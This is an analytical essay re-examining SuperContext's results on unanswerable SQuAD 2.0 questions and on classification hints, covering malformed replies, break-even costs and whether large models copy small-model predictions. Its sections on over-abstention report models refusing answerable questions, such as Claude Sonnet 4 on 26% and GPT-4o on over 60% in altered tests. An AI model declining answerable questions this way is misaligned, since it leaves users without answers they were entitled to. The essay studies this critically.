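If malformed replies counted as abstentions, a model that never produced valid JSON would have a no-answer accuracy of 100% and an EM of 50.1%. That EM is higher than in any of the Llama rows and than ChatGPT's with either set of examples.

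### How much of ChatGPT's gain remains?

Suppose the program counted ChatGPT's malformed replies as abstentions too. It would then have marked them correct only on unanswerable questions, which are 50.07% of the total. Dividing by that share converts them into points of no-answer accuracy:

```
with the hint:     8.44 / 0.5007 = 16.9 of the 54.65 points
without the hint:  2.72 / 0.5007 =  5.4 of the 32.35 points
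difference:        16.9 − 5.4    = 11.4 of the 22.30-point gain
```

(The last line uses unrounded values.) About half of the gain would therefore have come from malformed replies. Well-formed abstentions would have risen by about 11 points, from 26.9% to 37.8% of unanswerable questions.

A malformed reply could still help a reader, for example if ChatGPT explained in ordinary prose that the passage did not contain the answer. The prompt somewhat encourages this by telling the model to explain when a question makes no sense. Without the hint, 90% of the malformed replies would have been to unanswerable questions, which fits this possibility well.

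With the hint, by contrast, malformed replies rose on both types of question, by about 680 on unanswerable ones and about 720 on answerable ones, on the same assumption. If the extra replies were mostly abstentions in prose, ChatGPT must have abstained at least as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. More likely, the hint disrupted the format on both types, perhaps because ChatGPT sometimes commented on the suggested answer instead of giving its own in JSON. The share of answerable questions with a malformed reply would have risen from under 1% to about 13%, which could also explain some of the fall in has-answer accuracy.

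If we leave out the malformed replies, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions is 28% without the hint and 45% with it. This 17-point difference is probably the best estimate of the hint's effect if engineers fixed the formatting, as long as the questions with malformed replies were not unusual in other ways. So the hint probably made ChatGPT abstain more often, but by somewhat less than the published 22 points.

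ChatGPT's results are less clear than Llama's. With the hint, 57% of its malformed replies and 58% of its well-formed replies were marked correct. A scoring program that found the answers in malformed replies could also produce this result. In that case, the whole 22-point gain could be real.

If a user's software accepts only valid JSON, only well-formed correct replies are useful. ChatGPT gave such replies to 53.10% of questions without the hint and 49.24% with it, so the hint would have made it slightly worse overall for that user. This result doesn't depend on how the program treated malformed replies.

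According to their abstract, Yang and colleagues released their prompts, model checkpoints and outputs. Anyone could use those outputs to count how many of ChatGPT's malformed replies, about 1,760 with the hint and 360 without it, were real abstentions.

### The results for Llama

Llama's no-answer accuracy with the hint and 16 examples was 63.65%, the highest in the table. By the same calculation, if malformed replies counted as abstentions, they would account for 59.6 points of that score, and Llama would have given well-formed abstentions on only 4% of unanswerable questions. These would make up about a tenth of its well-formed replies to such questions.

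The published score for Llama without a hint makes the improvement look enormous, because it is only 3.72%. This score can't be right if the other figures in the row are. EM should equal the weighted average of the two accuracies:

```
EM implied by the two accuracies:    0.5007 × 3.72 + 0.4993 × 31.87 = 17.8
EM in the table:                     46.48
no-answer accuracy implied by EM:    (46.48 − 0.4993 × 31.87) / 0.5007 = 61.0
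```

If no-answer accuracy were about 61% before the hint, the gain would be less than three points instead of sixty. Malformed replies would again account for almost all of that 61%.

The figure of 3.72% may come from a different run. *llama squad* also lists a no-answer accuracy of exactly 3.72% for Llama2-7B-chat without fine-tuning. Its other figures for that model differ from the paper's, and its EM of 18.76% is consistent with the low no-answer score. The single-turn fine-tuned rows in the two tables match to two decimal places in all five columns, so they almost certainly describe the same run. Yang and colleagues do not mention the repository. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the repository to July 2023, about five months before Yang and colleagues posted their paper. However, the available copies of the repository's results are later than the paper, so they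 don't establish which table came first.

A shared source would also explain why malformed replies received no credit in the fine-tuned rows. In *llama squad*, the overall EM almost exactly equals the share of valid JSON multiplied by valid EM in all but one of the rows that report these figures, including those for the Llama 2 models. Its scoring program therefore probably counts malformed replies as wrong. The paper's table would then combine results from two scoring rules.

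Yang and colleagues report that SuperContext had the best EM of the Llama systems, at 47.91% compared with 47.22% for single-turn fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would come out ahead if malformed replies were scored the same way for both. If they counted as wrong, SuperContext's EM would be 18.06% and the fine-tuned model's would stay at 47.22%. If they counted as abstentions, the fine-tuned model's EM would rise by about 1.4 points to about 48.6%, assuming that half of its malformed replies were to unanswerable questions.

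The figures in the row for Llama with 16 examples are inconsistent. The two accuracies imply an EM of 32.6%, but the table gives 37.56%. The has-answer accuracy of 6.08% also means that about 3.0% of all questions were answerable and answered correctly, but only 1.5% of all questions received a reply that was both well formed and correct. The other correct answers would have to come from malformed replies, which the program was supposed to treat as abstentions, so either one of the figures is wrong or the rule had exceptions. The multi-turn row has a smaller discrepancy, with an implied EM of 25.3% compared with 25.70% in the table. In the four ChatGPT rows, the accuracies and EM agree to the second decimal place.

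Yang and colleagues also conclude that in-context examples helped Llama with unanswerable questions but hurt it on answerable ones. The rise from 3.72% to 58.99% on unanswerable questions is weak evidence for this, because the first number is doubtful and most of the replies counted in the second were probably malformed. With the examples, 71.5% of Llama's replies were malformed, so the examples may mainly have disrupted its output. Adding the hint to the same 16 examples raised has-answer accuracy from 6.08% to 32.12% and the share of valid JSON from 28.50% to 41.73%. The hint therefore probably helped Llama in this comparison, but mostly on answerable questions.

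### Another baseline for ChatGPT

*llama squad* also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, on a random sample of 1,000 questions without a hint. The results were closer to the paper's results with the hint than to its unassisted baseline, even though the prompt was nearly the same as the baseline's. The replies were valid JSON 83.80% of the time, and valid EM was 56.80%, compared with 85.18% and 57.81% for SuperContext.

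Without a hint, GPT-3.5's no-answer accuracy in *llama squad* was 40.78%, with malformed replies earning nothing. If only well-formed abstentions counted in the paper, ChatGPT's no-answer accuracy there would be 26.9% without the hint and 37.8% with it. GPT-3.5 therefore abstained about as often without a hint in *llama squad* as it did with one in the paper. If the malformed replies in *llama squad* had counted as abstentions and half of them were to unanswerable questions, its no-answer accuracy there would have been about 57%, slightly above SuperContext's 54.65%.

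The hint may still have had an effect. The sample had only about 500 unanswerable questions, so its no-answer accuracy has a margin of error of about four points. The repository does not specify which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo it used, and OpenAI changed the model several times. Still, has-answer accuracy without a hint was 54.10% in one test and 79.35% in the other, a larger difference than the one Yang and colleagues attribute to the hint. When the baseline varies this much with the set-up, a comparison using one prompt and one model version is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

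### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the SQuAD 2.0 experiment, or to have tested this kind of hint from a separate small model on unanswerable questions with a newer large model. Yang and colleagues listed GPT-4, PaLM, Falcon and Claude as models for later study, all of which are now old.

Without hints, no-answer accuracy varies widely between models. On a sample of 1,000 questions in *llama squad*, GPT-4 had a no-answer accuracy of 77.08%, well above ChatGPT's score with the hint, although its has-answer accuracy was only 50.30%. Its replies were almost all valid JSON, so malformed replies can't explain the high no-answer score. Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size as the Llama model in the experiment, had a no-answer accuracy of 37.21% and a has-answer accuracy of 66.54%. Even if a hint adds 22 points to ChatGPT's no-answer accuracy, it could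 add much less for a model that already abstains on most unanswerable questions.

The closest later method appears in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which studied large reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. These models often showed signs of recognizing that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway. To address this, the method uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the large model's internal activity as input. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable, and this estimate determines when a prompt is added to guide the model.

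Like SuperContext, this method uses a classifier's prediction to change the text that the large model works from. But its classifier is a probe that detects something the large model has already represented internally, while RoBERTa-large processes the passage independently and might detect something the large model missed. The probe also needs access to the large model's internal activity, so outside developers can't use it with a model available only through a company's website or API. The method's success or failure would be weak evidence about whether a hint from a separate model works.

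Some evidence suggests that newer models could still benefit from a small model's predictions. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on several datasets, including SQuAD. A trained classifier and a detector based on the models' internal activity both identified more of the unanswerable questions than prompting the models did, even with a prompt that mentioned abstaining.

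Neither the internal detector nor the classifier was consistently better on datasets it had not been trained on. Averaged by dataset, the internal detector beat the classifier by 1.8–11.9% on SQuAD and two others, but the classifier was better by 8.4–12.2% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The study did not put the predictions into a prompt. For models of this size, then, a classifier can still supply information that prompting alone does not elicit, but nobody has shown that the models would use it well as a hint.

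## What does the gain cost on answerable questions, and when is it worth paying?

With the hint, ChatGPT's no-answer accuracy rose by 22.30 points and its has-answer accuracy fell by 18.64. Yang and colleagues mention that ChatGPT did best on answerable questions without the hint, but they do not discuss when a user should accept the loss. The decision depends on how many of the user's questions are unanswerable and how much worse a hallucination is than a missed answer.

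### The break-even share

Let π be the share of questions that are unanswerable. Adding the hint changes overall accuracy, in percentage points, by

```
22.30π − 18.64(1 − π)
```

The hint's net effect on accuracy is zero when the share of unanswerable questions, π, is 18.64 / (18.64 + 22.30), or 45.5%, with a margin of sampling error of about three points. The hint raises overall accuracy above that share and lowers it below. Unanswerable questions make up 50.07% of the SQuAD 2.0 development set, which is only slightly above the break-even share. If about half of the 22-point gain on unanswerable questions came from malformed replies that are useless to the user, the break-even share rises to about 63%.

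Accuracy counts a hallucination and a missed answer as equally bad. Suppose that a hallucination on an unanswerable question is λ (lambda) times as bad as a failure on an answerable one. The hint is then worth using when 22.30πλ is greater than 18.64(1 − π), which gives

```
λ > 0.836 × (1 − π) / π
```

| Unanswerable share | Change in accuracy (points) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50.07% (development set) | +1.9 | 0.83 |
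| 33.3% | −5.0 | 1.7 |
| 20% | −10.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | −14.5 | 7.5 |

For example, if 100 of a company's 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the hint prevents about 22 hallucinations and loses about 168 right answers. The company should use the hint only if one hallucination does more harm than seven or eight missing answers. That could be true for a system that reports drug doses, but probably isn't for one that helps staff find the holiday policy.

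*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested commercial retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products, which search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost four. At that penalty, the hint would be worth using if more than 17% of questions were unanswerable. But the collection contained one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, and only 18 of those documents lacked the answer. With so few unanswerable questions, the hint would be worth using only if the penalty, λ, exceeded about 46.

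These calculations assume that both accuracies stay the same in the new mix. ChatGPT processes each question separately, so changing the proportions alone shouldn't affect them. However, a user's unanswerable questions may be less misleading than those in SQuAD 2.0, and the small model may give worse hints on unfamiliar documents. The table uses the hint as published, but engineers who knew that only 10% of their questions were unanswerable could adjust the small model to predict "no answer" less often, which should reduce the loss.

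### What happened to the lost answers?

The formula counts every failure on an answerable question equally, but a wrong answer is usually worse than an abstention. We can account for this by scoring the replies like the exam answers discussed earlier, deducting *L* points for each wrong answer, whether or not the question is answerable.

If all the lost right answers became abstentions, each would lower the score by one point, and the formula would hold with *L* in place of λ. If they all became wrong answers, perhaps because ChatGPT copied a wrong span from the hint, each would lower the score by 1 + *L* points. With a third of 1,000 questions unanswerable, the hint would then prevent 74 hallucinations but cause 124 new wrong answers, so it would not be worth using at any penalty. Even on the development set, it would be worth using only if *L* were above about five.

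The actual result could also be better than the formula suggests, because the hint may have turned some of ChatGPT's existing wrong answers into abstentions. Anyone deciding whether to use the method should therefore count wrong answers and abstentions separately on the answerable questions.

### Better judgment or more reluctance?

A program could also raise no-answer accuracy by replacing some of ChatGPT's unassisted replies with "?" at random, without reading the question or the passage. To match the hint's 54.65%, it would have to replace about a third of them:

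```
replacement rate:     (54.65 − 32.35) / (100 − 32.35) = 0.330
has-answer accuracy:  79.35 × (1 − 0.330)             = 53.2
```

With the hint, has-answer accuracy was 60.71%, 7.5 points higher than with random replacement. Going by the published figures, then, the hint gave ChatGPT some help in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Most of the gain didn't require that help, though. Randomly replacing 23.5% of answers with abstentions would lower has-answer accuracy to the same 60.71% and raise no-answer accuracy to 48.2%, which accounts for 15.9 of the 22.3 points gained. The other 6.4 points reflect better discrimination between answerable and unanswerable questions.

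Even those points depend on how we score malformed replies. If they counted as abstentions in the published scores and we give them no credit instead, no-answer accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 37.8%. Random replacement could match that rise while keeping has-answer accuracy at about 67.5%, so the hint would have done worse than chance.

Random replacement is also an easy baseline to beat. A harder one would abstain on the questions where ChatGPT's own confidence seemed lowest, for instance by asking each question twice and abstaining when the answers disagreed, as Kalai and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro. Yang and colleagues did not test such a baseline.

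Better abstention does not have to reduce accuracy on answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft, written from wiki pages as they stood in March 2025, and 300 unanswerable ones, written from pages created later. It tests 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. With five retrieved passages instead of none, correct abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 17.1% to 56.4% on average, and the share of answerable questions that the models attempted rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. Both figures improved in 33 of the 40 configurations.

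Retrieved passages contain answers, so they are more useful than a hint. A hint from a good reading model also adds new information and could in principle improve accuracy on both answerable and unanswerable questions, but with ChatGPT it improved accuracy only on the unanswerable ones.

### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers have a standard way to separate judgment from reluctance. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study systems that answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

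```
coverage       = questions answered / all questions
selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered
```

In this setting, any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk too, because the system also answers questions on which its confidence is lower. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

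A system that ranked its answers perfectly would give all its right answers before any wrong ones. Without the hint, ChatGPT answered 39.6% of all the questions correctly, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered that many with no errors. Rabanser and Papernot plot accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered, and measure how far a real system's curve falls below this ideal. A method that helps the model judge which of its answers are right brings the curve closer to the ideal, while one that only makes the model more reluctant to answer moves it to a different point on the same curve. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order does not change the curve.

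The published results for ChatGPT don't determine either quantity exactly, because we don't know how many of its failures on answerable questions were abstentions. They do set limits:

| | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73–84% | 46–53% |
| ChatGPT with hint | 53–73% | 43–58% |

We get the lower end of each range by assuming that all those failures were abstentions, and the upper end by assuming that none were. The hint lowered coverage under either assumption. But the two ranges for risk overlap, so we can't tell whether the answers ChatGPT still gave became more reliable.

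Even exact figures would give only one point for each system, and two points at different levels of coverage usually can't show which system has the better curve. The results of Thakur and colleagues illustrate the problem, although they report attempt and abstention rates instead of coverage and risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, more than any other configuration, and Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3%. But Gemini attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions, compared with 95.7% for Gemma, so it might just have been more reluctant to answer. With extended reasoning, Gemini attempted 96.0% of the answerable questions, almost the same as Gemma, but correctly abstained on only 73.7% of the unanswerable ones, so Gemma was clearly better at that attempt rate.

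Engineers could make the same kind of comparison for the hint. They would vary the threshold at which RoBERTa-large predicts "no answer", run ChatGPT with each set of hints, and plot the results next to a curve based on ChatGPT's own confidence. At temperature zero, they would need to rerun only the questions whose hints changed. If the hint gave lower risk at the same coverage, it would be improving ChatGPT's judgment. Yang and colleagues published results for only one set of hints, which gives one point on the hint's curve.

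### How often do current systems over-abstain?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured over-abstention in systems that answer from documents. None used hints from a small model, but they show how much caution can reduce performance on answerable questions.

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that models could not answer from memory. They made 54 unanswerable versions by removing the relevant documents, and six more by making the documents contradictory or incomplete. They tested 15 models in Japanese and English. The table shows results for four of the models, with both languages combined.

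| Model | Correct abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on five more of the 120 unanswerable questions than GPT-5, but it also abstained needlessly on 21 more of the 108 answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B abstained needlessly almost as often as Claude and still answered many questions it should have declined. Its problem was failing to tell the two kinds of question apart, more than being too cautious or not cautious enough. These samples are small, and language made a large difference for some models. Claude abstained needlessly on 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 of the 54 in English.

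Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in *RefusalBench*. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and altered the question or passage, for example by adding an ambiguity or removing a fact. Only the mild alterations left the question answerable. GPT-4o failed to refuse just 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Those had been altered to seem doubtful, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary questions. Across more than 30 models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that a model must be either too cautious or not cautious enough, but a correlation across models doesn't rule out reducing both errors in a single model.

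The prompt can matter as much as the model. In the main test by Thakur and colleagues, 37 of the 40 configurations attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions. The researchers then gave nine configurations one retrieved passage per question and told them to answer only from it. They declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones. However, only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage used to write them, so many of the abstentions on answerable questions would have been correct if judged by the passage alone.

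Poor retrieval can cause over-abstention in the same way. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested the same models with retrieved passages and with the full text, on 38 answerable and 12 unanswerable questions. The models refused 29–40% of the answerable questions with retrieval, compared with 16–18% with the full text. Overall scores were still similar, because the extra refusals were correct on the 12 unanswerable questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant documents also made models refuse questions they could have answered from memory.

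Among the commercial products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested, the one made by their own company, CustomGPT.ai, abstained most often, on 11.1% of questions. It correctly declined most of the 18 questions that the documents could not answer, but to reach 11.1% it must also have declined about 10% of the answerable ones. Google's product abstained on only 0.2% of questions and answered nearly every question that the documents did not cover. The two products' scores did not differ significantly when each wrong answer lost four points. When so few questions are unanswerable, declining a moderate share of the answerable ones can cancel out the benefit of even excellent abstention on the unanswerable ones.

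A change that makes a model answer more often can instead reduce accuracy on unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. By the same break-even calculation, search raises overall accuracy unless more than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval improved abstention, but their unanswerable questions had answers that were missing from the available documents. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the unanswerable questions concerned unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out necessary details, so searching was unlikely to help and could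 supply misleading text.

Training a model to abstain can produce a trade-off similar to the hint's. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to answer only from retrieved documents. It abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 52.2%, barely higher than the base model's 50.3%, so it had not become much better at choosing which questions to answer.

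*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reports a better result from training models on matched versions of each question, with passages that supported the answer, conflicted with it or had no bearing on it. The models learned to abstain when retrieval had missed the answer, with no statistically detectable loss of accuracy when the passage supported an answer. The study did not extend this result to partly relevant passages, where the model has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. SQuAD 2.0 consists largely of such passages.

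## Does the large model weigh the small model's advice or copy it?

In the published classification tests, large models followed the small model's prediction almost every time, and their few overrides were right somewhat more often than wrong. A large model that copied every prediction would be exactly as accurate as the small model, so there would be no reason to run it. It improves on the small model only if its overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

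Yang and colleagues did not publish override rates for SQuAD 2.0, but ChatGPT can't have copied nearly as much there. deepset's *roberta-large for QA*, a public reading model of the same type and size as the one that supplied the hints, has an EM of 85.2% on the development set, compared with 57.68% for ChatGPT with the hint. If the hints were about as accurate as deepset's model, ChatGPT's output differed from a correct hint on at least 27% of the questions, counting malformed replies.

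### How often did the large models override the hint?

On 43,728 out-of-distribution classification items, ChatGPT overrode 3.02% of the small model's predictions, and 57.88% of those overrides replaced a wrong label with the right one. On a slightly smaller set, Llama2-7B-chat overrode 0.50% of the predictions, and 52.13% of its overrides corrected a wrong label.

These percentages correspond to about 1,320 overrides by ChatGPT, of which 764 were corrections. Nearly all the others changed a right label to a wrong one, because most of the tasks have only two labels. The net gain was a little over 200 items, or about half a percent of the total. Llama made fewer than 200 overrides, too few to distinguish 52% from an even split. The task-by-task figures for Llama imply a correction rate of about 58%, not 52%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

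| Task | ChatGPT overrode | Overrides that were right | Llama overrode | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.81% | 71% | 0.04% | 80% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 1.10% | 42% | 0.28% | 24% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 15.11% | 51% | 2.49% | 39% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 3.92% | 54% | 0.87% | 66% |
| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 1.40% | 82% | 2.05% | 89% |
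| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 1.92% | 69% | 0% | – |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 8.27% | 53% | 0% | – |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 2.87% | 74% | 0.25% | 17% |

QNLI is the most relevant of these tasks, because deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question is close to deciding whether a question is unanswerable. A third of ChatGPT's overrides were on QNLI. On this task, ChatGPT corrected about 220 of the small model's errors and introduced about 213 new ones, a net gain of seven items out of 2,866.

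Yang and colleagues compare the correction rates with 50%, which they call the rate for random guessing, but on a task with two labels 50% is the break-even point. If ChatGPT had flipped labels at random on QNLI, its overrides would have been right only 17% of the time, which is how often the small model was wrong. Its actual overrides did better, correcting 44% of the small model's errors and spoiling only 9% of its right answers. So ChatGPT had some ability to tell good hints from bad ones, but the small model was right so much more often than it was wrong that the gains and losses almost canceled out.

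Xu and colleagues found even less overriding on two of the three SuperICL tasks they analyzed. Their large model, text-davinci-003, overrode 0.22% of the small model's predictions on MNLI and 0.23% on SST-2, and most or all of those overrides were right. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, it overrode 12.5%, and 64.71% of those overrides were right. These figures can't come from the same run as the paper's main accuracy results, because SuperICL scored 0.63 points higher than the small model on MNLI, and changing 0.22% of the labels could add at most 0.22 points.

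The large model often does best by copying the small model's predictions. With ordinary in-context examples, Llama 2 7B scored only 47.45% on MNLI. When Xu and colleagues added RoBERTa-large's predictions to the prompt, it scored 88.68%, exactly the same as RoBERTa-large alone. Llama 2 was so weak at the task that it had little to add, so following the predictions served it well. On an Urdu version of the task, text-davinci-003 overrode predictions it should have followed. It scored 51.18% on its own and 57.90% with predictions from a small multilingual model, which scored 63.57% alone.

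### Does it help to include the small model's confidence?

When Yang and colleagues removed the small model's confidence from the prompt, ChatGPT's scores matched the small model's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks. It is much more likely that ChatGPT copied the labels than that it overrode some of them and the effects on its score canceled out exactly on all seven tasks.

MNLI was the exception. Without the small model's confidence in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 77.21%, compared with the small model's 87.30%, and Llama also scored about ten points below the small model. It would be strange for both large models to copy the small model's predictions faithfully on other tasks but reject many correct ones on this task. MNLI has three labels, so a fault in how the program handled one of them might explain both results.

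With the small model's confidence included in the prompt, ChatGPT's average was 80.05, compared with 78.43 without it and 79.86 for the small model alone. Yang and colleagues call the improvement significant, but MNLI alone accounts for about four fifths of it. On the other tasks, the confidence seems to have led ChatGPT to override a few of the small model's predictions instead of copying them all, with a very small net benefit.

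The evidence for Llama is mixed:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 76.84 |
| Llama with hint, no confidence | 75.68 |
| Llama with hint and confidence, zero-shot | 73.89 |
| Llama with hint, confidence and 16 examples | 79.08 |

Adding the confidence without examples lowered the average. The task scores in that row average about 71.5, which is below the reported average, so the fall may have been larger. On the similarity task, the score dropped from 80.74 to 45.67. With both the confidence and 16 examples, Llama beat the small model, but almost all of its advantage came from MRPC, where it scored 54.63 to the small model's 37.59. The paper doesn't specify whether the prompt without confidence contained examples, so the result in the last row could come from the confidence, the examples or both.

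As another argument for including the confidence, Yang and colleagues show that both large models were more accurate on items where the small model was more confident. This pattern doesn't show that the large models used the confidence number. A model that copied every hint would produce the same pattern, as long as the small model was more accurate when it was more confident. The paper's chart for the small model alone has a similar upward slope.

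Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test, removing the confidence from prompts with and without solved examples. The results for MRPC, in percent, were:

| | With confidence | Without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With 32 examples | 86.03 | 83.09 |
| Without examples | 83.59 | 83.58 |

RoBERTa-large alone also scored 83.09%. Removing the confidence eliminated the whole gain when the prompt included examples, but made no difference when it didn't. On MNLI and SST-2, the differences were in the same direction but all below 0.6 points.

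The MRPC development set has only 408 pairs, so the drop from 86.03% to 83.09% is a difference of 12 pairs. When Xu and colleagues tried five sets of examples with the confidence included, accuracy ranged from 84.31% to 87.99%. This was higher than RoBERTa-large alone in all five cases, so the gain is probably real, but the choice of examples affected accuracy about as much as the confidence did.

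### Why might examples make the confidence useful?

Examples show the large model how often the small model's hints were wrong at different levels of confidence, so it can infer roughly how low the confidence should be before it overrides a hint. Without examples, it has to rely on the small model's stated confidence, even if that confidence is badly calibrated.

The overrides on MRPC fit this explanation, because they were concentrated among pairs on which RoBERTa-large had low confidence. On pairs with confidence below 0.7, SuperICL was right 75.61% of the time. Flipping every label in this group would have been right 63.40% of the time, so the large model did more than flip every doubtful label.

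The second figure also shows that RoBERTa-large was badly calibrated. If flipping every label gives 63.40% accuracy, the original labels were right only 36.60% of the time, although the stated confidence was at least 50%. A large model that took that confidence literally would have followed most of these hints, but a few low-confidence mistakes in the examples would have given it reason to override them.

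Both percentages are consistent with a group of 41 pairs, of which SuperICL got 31 right and the flipping rule got 26. If the group was that size, the flipping rule would have raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the whole MRPC set from 83.1% to 85.8%, nearly the same as SuperICL's 86.0%. The threshold of 0.7 was chosen after the results were known, so the rule might do worse on new data. Still, most of the gain on this task might have been possible without a large model.

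The examples may instead help by showing that the final label can differ from the hint, or by teaching the task, since text-davinci-003 received no written instructions. Thirty-two examples may also be too few to teach the model much about calibration. RoBERTa-large gets about 17% of new MRPC pairs wrong, so 32 pairs would include five or six mistakes, and probably fewer here because the examples came from its own training data. Researchers could test the calibration explanation by shuffling the confidence scores among the examples, which should remove the gain if the large model was learning how reliable each score was.

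An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Xu and colleagues asked whether the small model's output mostly determined the final answer, and requested a comparison of the large model's overrides with and without the small model's confidence in the prompt. Xu and colleagues agreed to add this comparison, but the published paper shows only the overrides made with the confidence. Pairs that are difficult for RoBERTa-large may also be ambiguous, so the large model might disagree with it more often on those pairs even without the confidence in the prompt.

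### How do newer models respond to a stated probability or accuracy?

In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) ran the closest recent test of the method. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to predict which credit card clients would default. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The prompt gave the forest's probability of default and its yes-or-no decision for the client in question and for 12 solved examples. Each example's prediction came only from trees that had not been trained on that example. This avoids the problem in SuperICL, where the small model had been trained on the examples' correct labels.

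AUC measures how well each system ranked clients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. In the comparison below, both Claude prompts include the same eight facts about each client.

| | AUC | Share of defaulters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude without the forest's output | 0.723 | 54.3% |
| Claude with the forest's output | 0.782 | 49.1% |
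| Random forest alone | 0.790 | 37.3% |

Claude flagged many defaulters that the forest missed, so it did not copy the forest's decisions. But it may have mostly copied the forest's ranking and used a lower threshold for predicting a default. Lowering the forest's own threshold would also flag more defaulters. In a separate test on a larger sample, a forest trained to give more weight to defaulters had a slightly better balance of correct and false alarms than Claude with the hint did in the main test. The study shows that a current model can use a classifier's output to improve its ranking, but not that the combination is better than a well-adjusted classifier. It also didn't test giving Claude the forest's decision without the probability, so it can't show what the probability contributed.

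A probability in a prompt is useful only if the model responds to different values in roughly the right way. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this with four-option multiple-choice questions. They told the model which option a predictor had chosen, and that the predictor was correct with probability *r* and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. They varied *r* while keeping the suggested option the same.

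There is a mathematically correct response. If the suggested option is right, the predictor chooses it with probability *r*. If it is wrong, the predictor chooses it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The ratio of these is 3*r*/(1 − *r*), and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of the suggested option by this ratio. In terms of log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the hint should therefore add

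```
log( 3r / (1 − r) )
```

to the model's initial value for that option. When *r* is 25%, the predictor is no better than chance and the shift should be zero. Below 25%, the suggestion is evidence against the option, so the shift should be negative. Guo and colleagues estimated the actual shifts by sampling hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
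|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

For scale, a shift of 1.6 would raise a probability of 50% to 83%. Gemma barely responded to the stated accuracy, so it gave far too much weight to a useless predictor and too little to an excellent one. Qwen responded somewhat more and was close to correct when the stated accuracy was 95%, but it also followed useless predictors. Even when the prompt said the predictor was never right, both models chose its suggestion much more often than they did without a hint.

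The models did respond to how a hint was worded. A hint attributed to a professor had a stronger effect than one attributed to the user's dog, and telling either model that an option was *not* the answer made it less likely to choose that option. A warning not to rely on a quoted suggestion reduced but did not eliminate its effect. This may help explain why ChatGPT seems to have followed SuperContext's hints more closely in classification, where the prompt said they came from a fine-tuned model, than on SQuAD 2.0, where the prompt called the hint only "a potential answer". It also suggests that engineers should test a verbal warning such as "this prediction is unreliable" alongside a low confidence score.

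These results may not hold for larger models, since the models tested had only 2 to 4 billion parameters. The experiment's prompts also gave the predictor's general accuracy, whereas SuperContext gives a separate confidence for each item. None of the experiment's prompts included solved examples to show how reliable the predictor had been.

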